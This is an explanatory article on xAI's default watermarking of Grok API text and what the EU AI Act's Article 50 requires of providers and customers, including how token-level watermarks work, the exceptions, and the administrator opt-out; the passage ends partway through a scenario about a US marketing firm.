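# xAI's default watermark on Grok API text and the EU AI Act

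## What xAI changed on 7 November 2026

On 7 November 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok language models, began adding an invisible watermark to text that customers get through its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Grok and receives text back. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a program can test for if it has the right secret number, called the key. xAI applies the watermark by default worldwide and cites the European Union's AI Act as the reason. The Act requires companies that offer generative AI to make generated text identifiable by machine, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, a notice from a rival under the same duty.

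Customers had about a week's warning. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site on 1 November, lists seven affected models: grok-4.7, grok-4.6, grok-4.5, grok-4.3 and three versions of grok-4.20. The reasoning version of grok-4.20 works through a problem in writing before it answers, the non-reasoning version answers straight away, and the multi-agent version sets several agents to work on one request. xAI labels grok-4.7, not grok-4.20, its latest model. The change covers all regions, so even a firm in São Paulo whose customers all live in Brazil receives marked text unless an administrator of its team switches the mark off for that model.

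The list seems to cover all the text models xAI offered at the time. Real Python, a site for programmers, describes a family led by grok-4.7, with 4.6, 4.5 and 4.3 still available and separate models for images, video and speech. The API's watermark cannot cover Grok-1, an early model that xAI released for anyone to run on their own machine. Grok 4.8, a later model, is not on the list, and it is unclear whether it carries the watermark. The list names individual models, the latest being 4.7, so it gives no reason to assume that later ones are added automatically.

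The only evidence that marking began on 7 November is xAI's own statement. *Output Watermarking*, a documentation page from SpaceXSI (xAI's newest name), describes how the API "marks text generated by Grok models with an invisible watermark". But the page was already online on 1 November, so its present tense doesn't confirm that marking began on the 7th. Customers can't see the watermark in Grok's replies, so confirming the date would require running a detector on text generated before and after it.

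xAI had no text watermark in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers by a nonprofit that grades them on safety. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had none either. OpenAI had built one but kept it in research, and only Google had one in a product. As the EU AI Act's deadlines arrived, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a watermark (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). OpenAI followed in October and xAI in November.

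The xAI notice drew little attention. On 6 November, the day before xAI's default watermark began, Hamamoto (2026) revised *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, a survey for a Japanese consultancy, but could not find a help page about a text watermark in Grok. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by IT之家, did notice the change and said that ChatGPT in North America was now the only model without a text watermark. He overstated this, because OpenAI announced its ChatGPT watermark only for the EU, as Hamamoto reports, so users in Asia or Africa also get unmarked text.

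### The company and its API

Elon Musk founded xAI, and SpaceX, his rocket company, absorbed it in February 2026. The name has changed twice since. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). On 4 October Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The legal entity kept the older name. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, users contract with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company that calls itself SpaceXSI. The watermarking page is therefore headed "SpaceXSI Docs" and uses the product name "SpaceX Super Intelligence API", whereas in May the same documentation still welcomed developers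 to xAI.

The Grok API lets programs use Grok without a person typing into a chat window. A program sends xAI's servers a prompt and the name of a model, the servers return text, and the program uses that text however its author decided. xAI's documentation in May 2026 included a short script that sends four prompts, among them requests for a joke and a haiku, to the reasoning version of grok-4.20, two at a time. For bulk work, xAI suggests summarising legal documents, classifying support tickets and reviewing backlogs of user posts.

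The same account works for both the Grok chatbot and the API, but the two are billed separately. API customers manage their spending and settings through a web console, where they belong to a team with its own administrators. SpaceXSI puts the chatbot under consumer terms and the API under enterprise terms.

This difference matters somewhat for a watermark. Someone who reads a reply in the Grok chatbot knows where it came from, but text from the API reaches readers inside another company's product, perhaps as a customer-service email or a product description, and they may see no sign that a model wrote it. The notice that IT之家 reports is about the API only and contains nothing about the chatbot.

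### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Short, common words are usually a single token, and long, rare ones may split into several. xAI charges by the token. SiliconANGLE gives the standard price of Grok 4.6, which xAI released on 12 August, as $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $6 per million the model returns.

To produce the next token, the model processes the prompt and its reply so far, then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the reply and the process repeats, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Because sampling involves chance, the same prompt often gives a differently worded reply the second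 time.

In the sentence "It was getting dark, so they ... the walk home," both "started" and "began" fit, and no reader would care which one appears. If the model gives each a probability of one half (a real model would leave a little for other words), sampling is a coin toss. By contrast, Android Authority takes a sentence from Anthropic's explanation of its own watermark in which Isaac Newton's most famous work was called "Principia ...". Only "Mathematica" is right there, and a competent model will give it nearly all the probability.

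Entropy measures this difference. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of the choice, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, and eight give 3 bits. If one word has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and sampling almost always produces the same word. Entropy varies from token to token within a sentence. The model may have several ways to begin a clause about Newton but only one way to finish the book's title. Some kinds of text have low entropy throughout, and Hamamoto gives code, strings of proper nouns and short greetings as examples.

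A text watermark influences the model's choice between words that are about equally likely. When the model could as easily write "started" as "began", a rule that depends on the key favours one of them, perhaps "began" here and "started" two paragraphs later. A single "began" is not evidence of a watermark, because half of all unmarked versions would contain it too. Over a longer passage, though, the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain, and a detector with the key can count them. Hamamoto compares the method to a loaded die, whose bias shows over fifty rolls but not in one. The token after "Principia" can carry almost none of the signal, because the model has no close alternatives to choose between.

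xAI's mark belongs to this broad family, if IT之家 is right that it enters through the model's selection of tokens. The company has not published the rule by which it tips the choice, or how hard it tips. The coin-toss picture therefore explains how such marks can exist at all, and it should not be read as a description of Grok's particular algorithm.

### Hidden characters, file metadata and style detectors

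Much of the confusion about "invisible watermarks" comes from other techniques with similar descriptions. One is to scatter invisible characters through a text. Unicode, the standard for encoding text on computers, includes characters that take up no width on the screen, such as the zero-width space, and a pattern of them can encode a label. The label often survives copying and pasting, but a one-line program can delete it without changing a word. IT之家 reports that xAI does not use this method. The signal in a statistical watermark consists of the words themselves, so removing it requires changing some of them.

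Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry body behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI tells its users that the record can name the tool that created the file, the time of creation and other details of its history. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard for material made without AI. A C2PA record can be far more specific than a watermark, which gives only a probability that a certain company's model contributed to the text. But because the record is attached to the file, it is lost when somebody copies a paragraph from a document into an email, and usually when somebody takes a screenshot. An API often returns only a string of text, which a customer's program inserts into a web page, so there is no file to attach a record to. Anthropic uses both techniques, with a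 watermark in Claude's text and C2PA credentials on supported files, so that one may survive if the other is lost.

Style detectors, which many schools and publishers already know, need no help from the company that made the model. Some learn from examples of human and machine prose, and others measure how predictable a passage is to a language model. Both kinds estimate how machine-like the writing seems, so they can judge text from any source, including models whose developers don't mark their output. But Hamamoto points to their well-documented bias against people who write English as a second language, and adds that they become less effective as models improve.

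A watermark detector calculates how likely the observed pattern would be in a text that someone wrote without the key. It does not judge how the prose sounds, so in principle a person with stiff or formulaic English is no more likely to match the secret pattern than anyone else. But Anthropic's system does not work for other companies' models, as Android Authority notes, and a detector for Grok's mark would presumably be just as narrow. It would find nothing in an essay by Claude, or in Grok text from a team whose administrator had opted out.

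In theory, a provider could do without marks and detectors by keeping a copy of everything its models write and searching those copies for any suspect passage. Hamamoto considers this method reliable but very damaging to privacy. At xAI, the search would cover only the last 30 days, because the company deletes older API requests and responses under the policy it described in May 2026.

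## What the AI Act requires of AI-generated text

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The technical means must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires marks in images, video and audio, but not in text.

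Article 50(2) is a few sentences long and leaves most of its terms undefined. The fullest official interpretation is in the European Commission's 50-page *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began, but they would not apply until it had formally adopted them in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

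### Who has to mark the text

The duty falls on providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service there under its own name, for money or for free. This applies wherever the company is based, according to the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider outside the EU also falls under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output. But the European Commission would not apply the duty to a foreign system that is not on the EU market merely because some of its output reaches the EU in a way that could not be foreseen.

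Organisations that use AI professionally are deployers, whose duties differ from those of providers. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private users have no such duty, and the Commission's examples of private use include students who have AI write their homework. The provider must still mark the text as AI-generated, because the exclusion for private use covers only deployers' duties.

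Article 50(2) applies to AI systems and does not mention models on their own. A model is the trained network that computes the next-token distribution, and a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. The European Commission accepts that general-purpose models are outside Article 50, but it encourages their developers to mark output at the model level, which makes compliance easier for companies that build on those models.

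This distinction is hard to apply to an API, which can look like either. Suppose a travel agency in Lyon builds a chatbot on Grok and offers it under its own name. The agency then appears to be the provider of a system, with xAI supplying the model, and the duty to mark falls on the agency. Now suppose an insurer connects the API to its existing letter-writing process without modifying Grok. The Commission treats a company as a provider if it sells a generative application that business customers can integrate into their processes without modification. If the Grok API counts as such an application, the duty falls on xAI.

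xAI's default watermark is useful in both cases. The Commission allows the provider of a system to rely on a mark that its model supplier has added, provided the mark is good enough, but that provider remains responsible for showing that it complies. The agency in Lyon could therefore leave Grok's watermark on and cite it. If it turned the watermark off, it would need another mark or an exception.

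The duty to mark AI-generated text applies to a complete system even if it is open source. The Commission treats a bare model as a component, so the publisher of open weights like those of Grok-1 does not have to mark what other people generate with them.

### A mark and a way to detect it

A mark is machine-readable if software can find and extract it without human help. A visible line such as "written by AI" may accompany the mark but can't replace it.

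The Act does not prescribe a watermark. Recital 133, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose, lists watermarks as one example of a marking technique. According to the European Commission's summary, the recital also lists metadata, cryptographic methods for proving where content came from, logging (keeping copies of what the system writes) and fingerprints, and allows other techniques and combinations. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of content, which the provider can store and later compare with the code of a suspect copy. Providers may also choose whether to apply the mark inside the model, during generation or afterwards.

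xAI was therefore free to comply by some other route, although metadata and logging suit plain text from an API badly.

Besides marking the text, the provider must make a means of detection available to people who may come across it. The Commission writes that a mark without one does not comply. The detection result must be something a person can read, such as a statement that the text is AI-generated. Even a company with a perfect watermark would not comply if it kept the key to itself and gave outsiders no way to submit a passage for checking.

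The Commission would like detectors to follow a public industry standard, so that any third party could build one and ideally run it on their own device without sending the text anywhere. It accepts that watermarking may not have such standards yet. Until it does, a provider may use its own detector or share one, as long as it works with other providers' detectors.

Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission counts first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to check a particular text opens the detector. This is much narrower than a literal reading, which could require a notice on every page that contains AI-written text. Under the Commission's reading, a provider complies even if readers who never check the text learn nothing from the watermark.

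The mark is also supposed to show how a text was produced, not who requested it. Some watermarks can carry a longer message than "AI-generated", so a provider could in principle include a customer number. The Commission rules this out for the purposes of Article 50(2), citing data protection law. It says providers should not process information about the content's creator and should delete any other personal data once the check is done.

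### The four qualities and technical feasibility

Before the guidelines appeared, the Commission paid for an independent study of whether any existing technique could meet the Act's requirements for text. The study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), compared watermarking, metadata, logging, style-based detection and a fifth group of techniques. Its definitions of the four qualities differ somewhat from those the Commission later adopted.

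| Quality | European Commission | Puccetti |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The provider can detect its marks, and people can tell its AI content from other content | The technique separates AI-generated from human-written text |
| Reliable | Detection is accurate under normal conditions, across everything the system generates | The technique works consistently across uses, and the mark is hard to learn and forge |
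| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The technique is mature and survives editing |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different providers' systems and techniques | One detection method could serve all providers and technologies |

Puccetti and the Commission differ mainly on forgery. Puccetti includes resistance to forgery in reliability, while the Commission's definitions do not mention forgery and cover it, if at all, under deliberate attacks. Forgery is a serious problem for a provider because a forged mark can make the provider appear responsible for text its model did not generate.

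Puccetti found that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but none meets all of them. Robustness conflicts with resistance to forgery. Suppose a watermark survives light editing, and Grok writes a paragraph stating that a medicine is safe for children. Someone inserts "not" and publishes the paragraph. The detector still finds the watermark and now attributes a false and possibly harmful statement to Grok. A digital signature in a file's metadata would expose the change, because it would no longer match the text, but anyone can delete the metadata.

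Using both methods adds only limited protection, because an attacker can delete the signature first and then edit the watermarked text, leaving a valid watermark and no sign of tampering. Puccetti still recommends the combination for general-purpose text generation, with logging and style-based detection as possible additions. He suggests watermarking for narrower products such as a customer-support assistant, and metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports. The Grok API can serve all of these uses, so no single recommendation fits it.

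Interoperability is the requirement furthest from being met. Puccetti concludes that no technique achieves it alone, because providers would have to agree with one another and with regulators. He outlines a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A member of the public would submit a text, and the verifier would check it for signed metadata. If it found none, it would pass the text to each participating company's detector and report the results. In a less centralized version, several trusted third parties would run such services.

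Providers must meet the Act's four requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission judges a provider's techniques together, so one may make up for another's weakness. It does not expect a company to invent a technique or adopt one that is still experimental. But it judges feasibility objectively, so a company can't use its own engineers' lack of time or skill as an excuse. Google already had a text watermark in a product by July 2025, so a large rival would have found it hard to argue a year later that marking text was infeasible.

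Feasibility also changes over time. The Commission expects providers to keep adapting their marks and detectors as accepted practice improves, so a watermark that is good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028.

### What the provider may leave unmarked

Article 50(2) has three exceptions. The duty does not apply

- to the extent that the system performs an assistive function for standard editing;
- to the extent that the system does not substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer, or its semantics (its meaning);
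- where the law authorises the system's use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences.

The Act does not define an assistive function, as Puccetti pointed out in a manuscript finished in January 2026. The Commission's guidelines now partly clarify the term with examples. Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication, for instance by correcting grammar or improving readability. Editing is no longer standard when it materially affects the meaning, style or intent of the text.

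If someone gives Grok a 500-word letter they wrote and asks it to correct the spelling, the result needs no mark. A German translation needs none either, even though the model generated every word, because the European Commission lists translation as a minor alteration. A 100-word summary does need a mark. The rule is less clear if they ask Grok to make the letter friendlier. Minor stylistic polishing is exempt, but a rewrite that changes the style, structure and meaning is not. A thorough change of tone probably counts as a rewrite.

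These exceptions depend on the output, so if a system both writes essays and corrects grammar, its essays must be marked but its corrections need not be. This distinction is difficult to make with a watermark that applies to everything a model writes, and API customers who only translate or proofread have a reason to want to turn the watermark off.

Some output is outside Article 50(2). The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it need not cover material that people are not meant to read and act on. It excludes source code and comments integral to it, messages that pass only between machines, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also excludes single words, image captions and button labels because they are so short.

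The exclusion for code extends to configuration files in JSON, a format that software reads easily. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers prose delivered in JSON. An online shop might ask Grok for a product description in JSON so that its software can place the text on a web page. Because shoppers will read the description, the Commission's reasoning suggests that it needs a mark despite the format.

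The European Commission waives marking for some business applications, but only if the output is strictly technical, is not meant to leave the company, and will be seen only by a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned. The company must also take precautions against foreseeable misuse. Repair instructions that a factory generates for its own technicians could qualify, but marketing copy and letters to customers could not.

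### The Transparency Code

A provider can comply in its own way or follow the Transparency Code, which the EU published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants contributed, including companies, academics and representatives of member states, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Section 1 covers providers' marking and detection duties, and Section 2 covers labelling by deployers. The Code is voluntary and adds no legal obligations, but the European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance.

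The law firm PLMJ lists two main kinds of mark in the Code: metadata with a digital signature and time stamp, and an imperceptible watermark that is hard to remove. Fingerprinting and logging complement them. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that free-form text needs only one layer of marking because it can't carry metadata. The Code requires that layer to be a watermark only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

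The threshold makes statistical sense because a pattern in word choice is harder to detect in a short passage. But it excludes much of what chatbots write. A support assistant that usually answers in three or four sentences could follow the Code and rarely watermark anything.

The Code's "very short text" is also much longer than the short output the Commission treats as outside the law. A 100-token email to a customer is still AI-generated text under Article 50(2), and a signatory can leave it unwatermarked only because the Code's agreed standard allows it. A company that has not signed the Code can't simply rely on the threshold, though it could cite the threshold as evidence of what experts considered feasible.

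Section 1 also contains commitments on detection. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a company must accept a section as a whole. A provider therefore can't commit to marking its text but decline the detection commitments. Model developers may sign Section 1 even if the law does not bind them directly, and so may companies that sell marking or detection tools.

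Signatories mainly gain predictability. Regulators will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the Code's measures, rather than starting by asking whether those measures were adequate. They may also treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. The European Commission states that declining to sign does not breach the Act, but a company that declines has to explain and document how its own methods satisfy Article 50. It may have to compare them with the Code's measures point by point, which the Commission calls a gap analysis, and it can expect more requests for information and access.

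xAI is one of the companies that have not signed. On 18 November 2026, eleven days after the date xAI gave for its watermark, the European Commission listed 103 signatories of Section 1. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but neither xAI nor SpaceX. xAI had been selective before. In 2025 it signed only the safety and security chapter of a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models, and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. Its absence from the Transparency Code is compatible with full compliance, but xAI has to make the case for its watermark and detection itself.

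### The deadlines and the Grok models

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU gave some providers more time through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

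The extra time comes from a new Article 111(4). Providers of generative systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duties. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from the start. The European Commission says nobody has to mark text generated before 2 August. The grace period did not cover Article 50(1), which requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

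Some of the seven Grok models came out before the August cut-off and others after it. Grok-4.20 was already in xAI's API documentation in May. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, ten days after the cut-off, and grok-4.7 came later. Judging by their version numbers, grok-4.3 and grok-4.5 probably came out between grok-4.20 and Grok 4.6. xAI gave 7 November as the watermark's starting date for all seven models, which was 25 days before the grace period ended but about twelve weeks after the release of Grok 4.6.

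Whether the grace period covered Grok 4.6 depends on what counts as the system. The system is arguably the Grok API, which was available well before August, and Grok 4.6 is a new component of it. The wording of the law gives this reading some support, since Article 50(2) and the grace period both concern systems. On this reading, xAI had until 2 December to comply.

One can also argue that xAI put a new system on the market when it released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and that the duty applied from that day. Customers select Grok 4.6 by name, and it has its own price. If a new model never counted as a new system, a company could have launched any number of models during the autumn and left all their text unmarked until December, even though the concession was meant for existing systems.

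The European Commission's guidelines do not settle whether upgrading a provider's own system makes it a new one, and their passage on the grace period does not discuss upgrades. In the nearest example, a company modifies another provider's system, for instance with new training data, and offers it under its own name. The Commission treats the result as a new system, but the provider also changes in that example, whereas xAI was upgrading its own product.

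On a third reading, xAI supplies only a model through the API, and its customers are the providers. The relevant date would then be the launch of each customer's own product, so a chatbot that launched in June might have had until December to comply, even if it switched to Grok 4.6 in August. Because all three readings are defensible, the dates alone do not establish that xAI broke the law. The dispute also concerns only a limited period, because the grace period has now ended for every system.

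### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Grok chatbot would therefore come under the AI Office, and so would the API if it counts as xAI's own system. The Lyon agency's chatbot, built on another company's model, would come under a national authority.

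Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone affected may complain. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

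xAI's position within SpaceX could make a large difference to the maximum. If an authority treated the whole group as the offending company, the 3% would apply to revenue from rockets and satellites too. The amount in a particular case depends on circumstances such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

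## What the API marks and who can switch it off

Suppose a furniture shop in Ghent uses grok-4.7 to write the product descriptions on its website. The shop's server sends xAI a prompt, the model's name and an API key, a password that identifies the shop's team and is unrelated to the secret key behind the watermark. Before Grok writes anything, xAI's software has to check whether the team's administrator has switched off the watermark for grok-4.7. If the administrator hasn't, xAI returns a watermarked description. The shop doesn't need to request the watermark or change its code.

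xAI marks ordinary text, structured outputs and the arguments of tool calls, according to SpaceXSI's watermarking page. Structured output is text in a fixed format. As SpaceXSI's *Structured Outputs* explains, the developer sends a schema, which lists the fields the software expects, and Grok replies in JSON that matches it. The shop's schema might ask for a name, a price and a description. The schema fixes the field names and the shop supplies the price, so nearly all the room for a watermark is in the description. That is also the part shoppers read.

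A tool call is a request from the model to run a program. If a customer writes that a table arrived scratched, Grok might call the shop's email program with an address, a subject line and an apology as arguments. If xAI marked only ordinary replies, the customer would receive an unmarked email. Many other arguments are order numbers or search terms that no person will read, and the Commission excludes messages that pass only between machines. By marking arguments as well as replies, xAI marks more than the Act requires, but it doesn't have to guess where each argument will end up.

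xAI informs developers about the watermark through a response header named `x-watermark`. A response header is a line of technical information that a server sends along with a reply, separate from the text. If the header is present, xAI applied the watermark to that reply. If it is missing, the reply should be unmarked, perhaps because the administrator opted out or because the model isn't one of the seven. A missing header gives no information about whether the law required a mark.

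Servers send headers before the text. When a reply arrives piece by piece, xAI has to send the header before Grok has finished writing, so the header can show that the watermark was on but not that the finished text contains enough of the pattern to detect. A reply like "Yes, until 6 pm" could come with the header and still be too short for detection. The shop's software also doesn't copy the header when it copies the description onto a web page. Many programs never record headers, so a header missing from the shop's logs doesn't prove that a text was unmarked.

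A customer who may have to prove that its text was marked should save the header with each text, because xAI may be unable to help later. Under SpaceXSI's enterprise terms, last updated on 27 October 2026, xAI normally deletes prompts and replies within 30 days. If a customer chooses zero data retention, xAI deletes both as soon as it has delivered the reply, or within an hour at most, and keeps no logs that contain them, even for legal compliance.

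### The Grok chatbot and Grok on X

xAI's watermark documentation leaves out the Grok chatbot and Grok on X, the social network where users can put questions to it. xAI appears to have made no public statement about a text watermark in either. Hamamoto's failure to find one in early November is weak evidence, because he also missed the API page. Curran's remark implies that all of Grok is marked, but he was reacting to a notice about the API.

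xAI's legal duty is clearer for the Grok chatbot than for products other companies build on the API. It's hard to say who provides those products, but xAI develops the chatbot and offers it under its own name. It also offers the chatbot in Europe, since SpaceXSI's consumer terms include special terms for residents of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. xAI must therefore mark the chatbot's text, and the last grace period ended on 2 December.

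xAI could be marking the chatbot's text without having announced it. Knowing which model the chatbot runs on wouldn't settle the question. One team can receive marked text from grok-4.7 while another team, whose administrator has opted out, receives unmarked text from the same model. xAI therefore almost certainly applies the watermark while it handles a request, and has not trained it into the model. It could do so for API requests and leave chatbot requests alone. But an unannounced watermark would not satisfy the Act, because the provider must also give people a way to detect it.

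### How a team opts out

The setting is in xAI's web console, where only a team's administrator can see it, so a programmer who has only one of the team's API keys can't switch the watermark off. The administrator chooses a model and gives the confirmation xAI requires, and the change takes effect within five minutes. Until then, the team may receive both marked and unmarked replies. This matters most to a team that switches the watermark back on and starts publishing at once. That team can check the header to see when marking has resumed.

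The setting applies to one model at a time and covers all the team's API keys, but the Act's exceptions depend on what each piece of text is. If a publisher uses grok-4.5 both to proofread manuscripts and to write blurbs, it can't switch the watermark off for the proofreading alone, even if the two jobs use different API keys. It could switch the watermark off for grok-4.5 and write the blurbs with grok-4.7, leaving the watermark on there. This works, but someone at the publisher has to know that the choice of model now determines whether a text is marked.

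Upgrading could also bring the watermark back unexpectedly, because each opt-out applies to one model. A team that has switched the watermark off for grok-4.5 will receive marked text when it moves to grok-4.7, unless the administrator opts out again. This is safer than the reverse, since an oversight adds an unnecessary mark rather than omitting a needed one.

xAI may also lock the watermark on for some models, so that no administrator can switch it off. The Act allows this. Its exceptions release a provider from the duty to mark certain text, but they don't give customers a right to unmarked text. A customer who needs unmarked output would have to use a model that isn't locked, or another company's.

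xAI gives its customers more freedom than Anthropic by letting them opt out of the watermark, which Anthropic doesn't allow for its newer models. xAI's refusal to sign the Transparency Code probably doesn't explain this difference. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff for people who write with AI, the Code requires companies' terms of service to forbid users from removing the watermark. Switching a watermark off before the text is generated is arguably different from removing it. OpenAI has signed the Code, and it leaves text from its API unmarked unless the developer asks for a watermark.

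### What the administrator's confirmation does in law

The administrator has to confirm that a legal exception applies and accept responsibility for marking and disclosure. This confirmation does not change whether the Act requires a mark. For example, if the team uses Grok to write advertisements from scratch for readers in Spain, no exception applies, even if the administrator has confirmed one.

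The effect of accepting responsibility depends on who the provider is. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that a company that embeds a vendor's model in a chatbot under its own brand is "very likely the provider". That advice concerns the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI, but providers also have the duty to mark text. On this view, the travel agency in Lyon with its own Grok-based chatbot already had the duty to mark, and its administrator is promising xAI to do what the law requires of the agency anyway.

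xAI's contract fits this view well. The SpaceXSI enterprise terms let a customer combine Grok with its own product in what they call a "Bundled Service" and offer the result to its users. The customer may not pass on access to Grok in any other form. xAI has no contract with those users, and the customer is liable for what they do. All this suggests a company that supplies a component to makers of finished products. But xAI can't settle the matter by its choice of words, because the Act defines a provider by what a company does. For the insurer with the letter-writing process, xAI may still be the provider.

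In that case, the confirmation can't transfer xAI's duty to the insurer. A market surveillance authority isn't a party to the contract, so it can still hold xAI responsible for unmarked text. Barnes & Thornburg warns its clients that Anthropic's compliance doesn't make a customer compliant. Likewise, xAI can't meet its own duty by relying on a customer's promise.

The confirmation may still help xAI if a customer falsely claimed an exception. xAI could argue that it was deceived, which bears on whether a breach was deliberate and therefore on the size of a fine. That argument would be weaker if xAI had reason to doubt the claim, for instance because an advertising agency said that it only corrected grammar. xAI could perhaps also try to recover its losses from the customer. It reserves the right to monitor how customers use its services, so it could check some of these claims. For a customer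 with zero data retention, it would have to check the text as it passed through, because nothing is kept afterwards.

A customer who opts out without a valid exception takes on a duty that is hard to fulfil. xAI has to add the watermark on its servers while Grok generates the text, so a customer who receives the finished text can't add it. The customer could instead attach signed metadata if it publishes the text as a file, keep copies for later comparison, or have everything rewritten by another company's model that marks its output.

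Customers who leave the watermark on also carry some risk. Suppose a fault at xAI stops the marking for a week and the agency in Lyon publishes unmarked text. The agency has to answer to the authority because it is the provider of its chatbot. xAI warrants that its services will broadly perform as documented, and the documentation includes the watermark. But if they don't, the warranty only requires xAI to try to fix the fault or, if that is impracticable, to let the customer leave with a refund of unused prepaid fees. The agency would have to pay any fine itself. It must also report the problem within 30 days of discovering it, and the only sign may be a missing header.

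Disclosure to readers is separate from marking. Barnes & Thornburg stresses that a grammar check is not enough review to exempt a publisher from labelling AI-written text on matters of public interest, and that the publisher should be able to document a real review. The firm also argues that an invisible watermark can't replace the label. The Commission has taken this position on deepfakes, and the firm expects the same principle to apply to text. A publisher that has to label its text must therefore do so whether Grok's watermark is on or off, so little changes when its administrator accepts responsibility for disclosure.

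xAI's contract adds a rule of its own: customers may not misrepresent Grok's output as the work of a human. The ban is not limited to marked text or to Europe, so opting out doesn't entitle anyone to claim that a person wrote the text.

### A grammar-correction tool in Germany

A company in Leipzig sells a browser extension that corrects grammar. When a user selects an email they have written, the extension sends it to grok-4.3 with an instruction to correct mistakes and change nothing else. The company's administrator opts out of the watermark for grok-4.3 and confirms that the exception for standard editing applies.

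The opt-out fits the Act here, whether the Leipzig company or xAI is the provider, because the Commission lists correcting grammar as an example of standard editing. It also benefits the user. ArentFox Schiff point out that a detector could flag a passage that is mostly a person's own work because AI helped to edit it. A job applicant who only had the commas in a cover letter corrected would not want an employer to see that result. The risk from a light correction is probably small, because a model that copies out someone else's sentences has few word choices in which to leave a pattern. The risk grows as the tool rewrites more.

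If the product does more than the administrator confirmed, the opt-out can leave text unmarked that needs a mark. For example, the company might later add a button that turns three bullet points into a complete email. The email is new text and needs a mark, but if the button also uses grok-4.3, the old setting leaves it unmarked. The same could happen without a new button if a user types "write a complaint to my landlord" into the correction box and Grok writes one. The company would be wise to run the new feature on a different model with the watermark on, and to test whether users can get the correction feature to write new text.

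The gap could also affect other companies. xAI allows its customers' users to build products on a Bundled Service. A newspaper group might build the Leipzig tool into its editing software and use it to draft short reports. Its developers could read on xAI's website that Grok's text is watermarked by default and assume that their tool's text is too. They have no access to the Leipzig company's console, and they won't see the response header unless that company passes it on. Customers must bind their users to terms at least as protective of xAI as their own, but this requirement doesn't ensure that the newspaper knows the watermark is off.

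### A marketing firm in the United States

A marketing firm in Denver uses grok-4.5 to write web pages and newsletters for American businesses. It has no customers in the EU, and its administrator wants to switch the watermark off.

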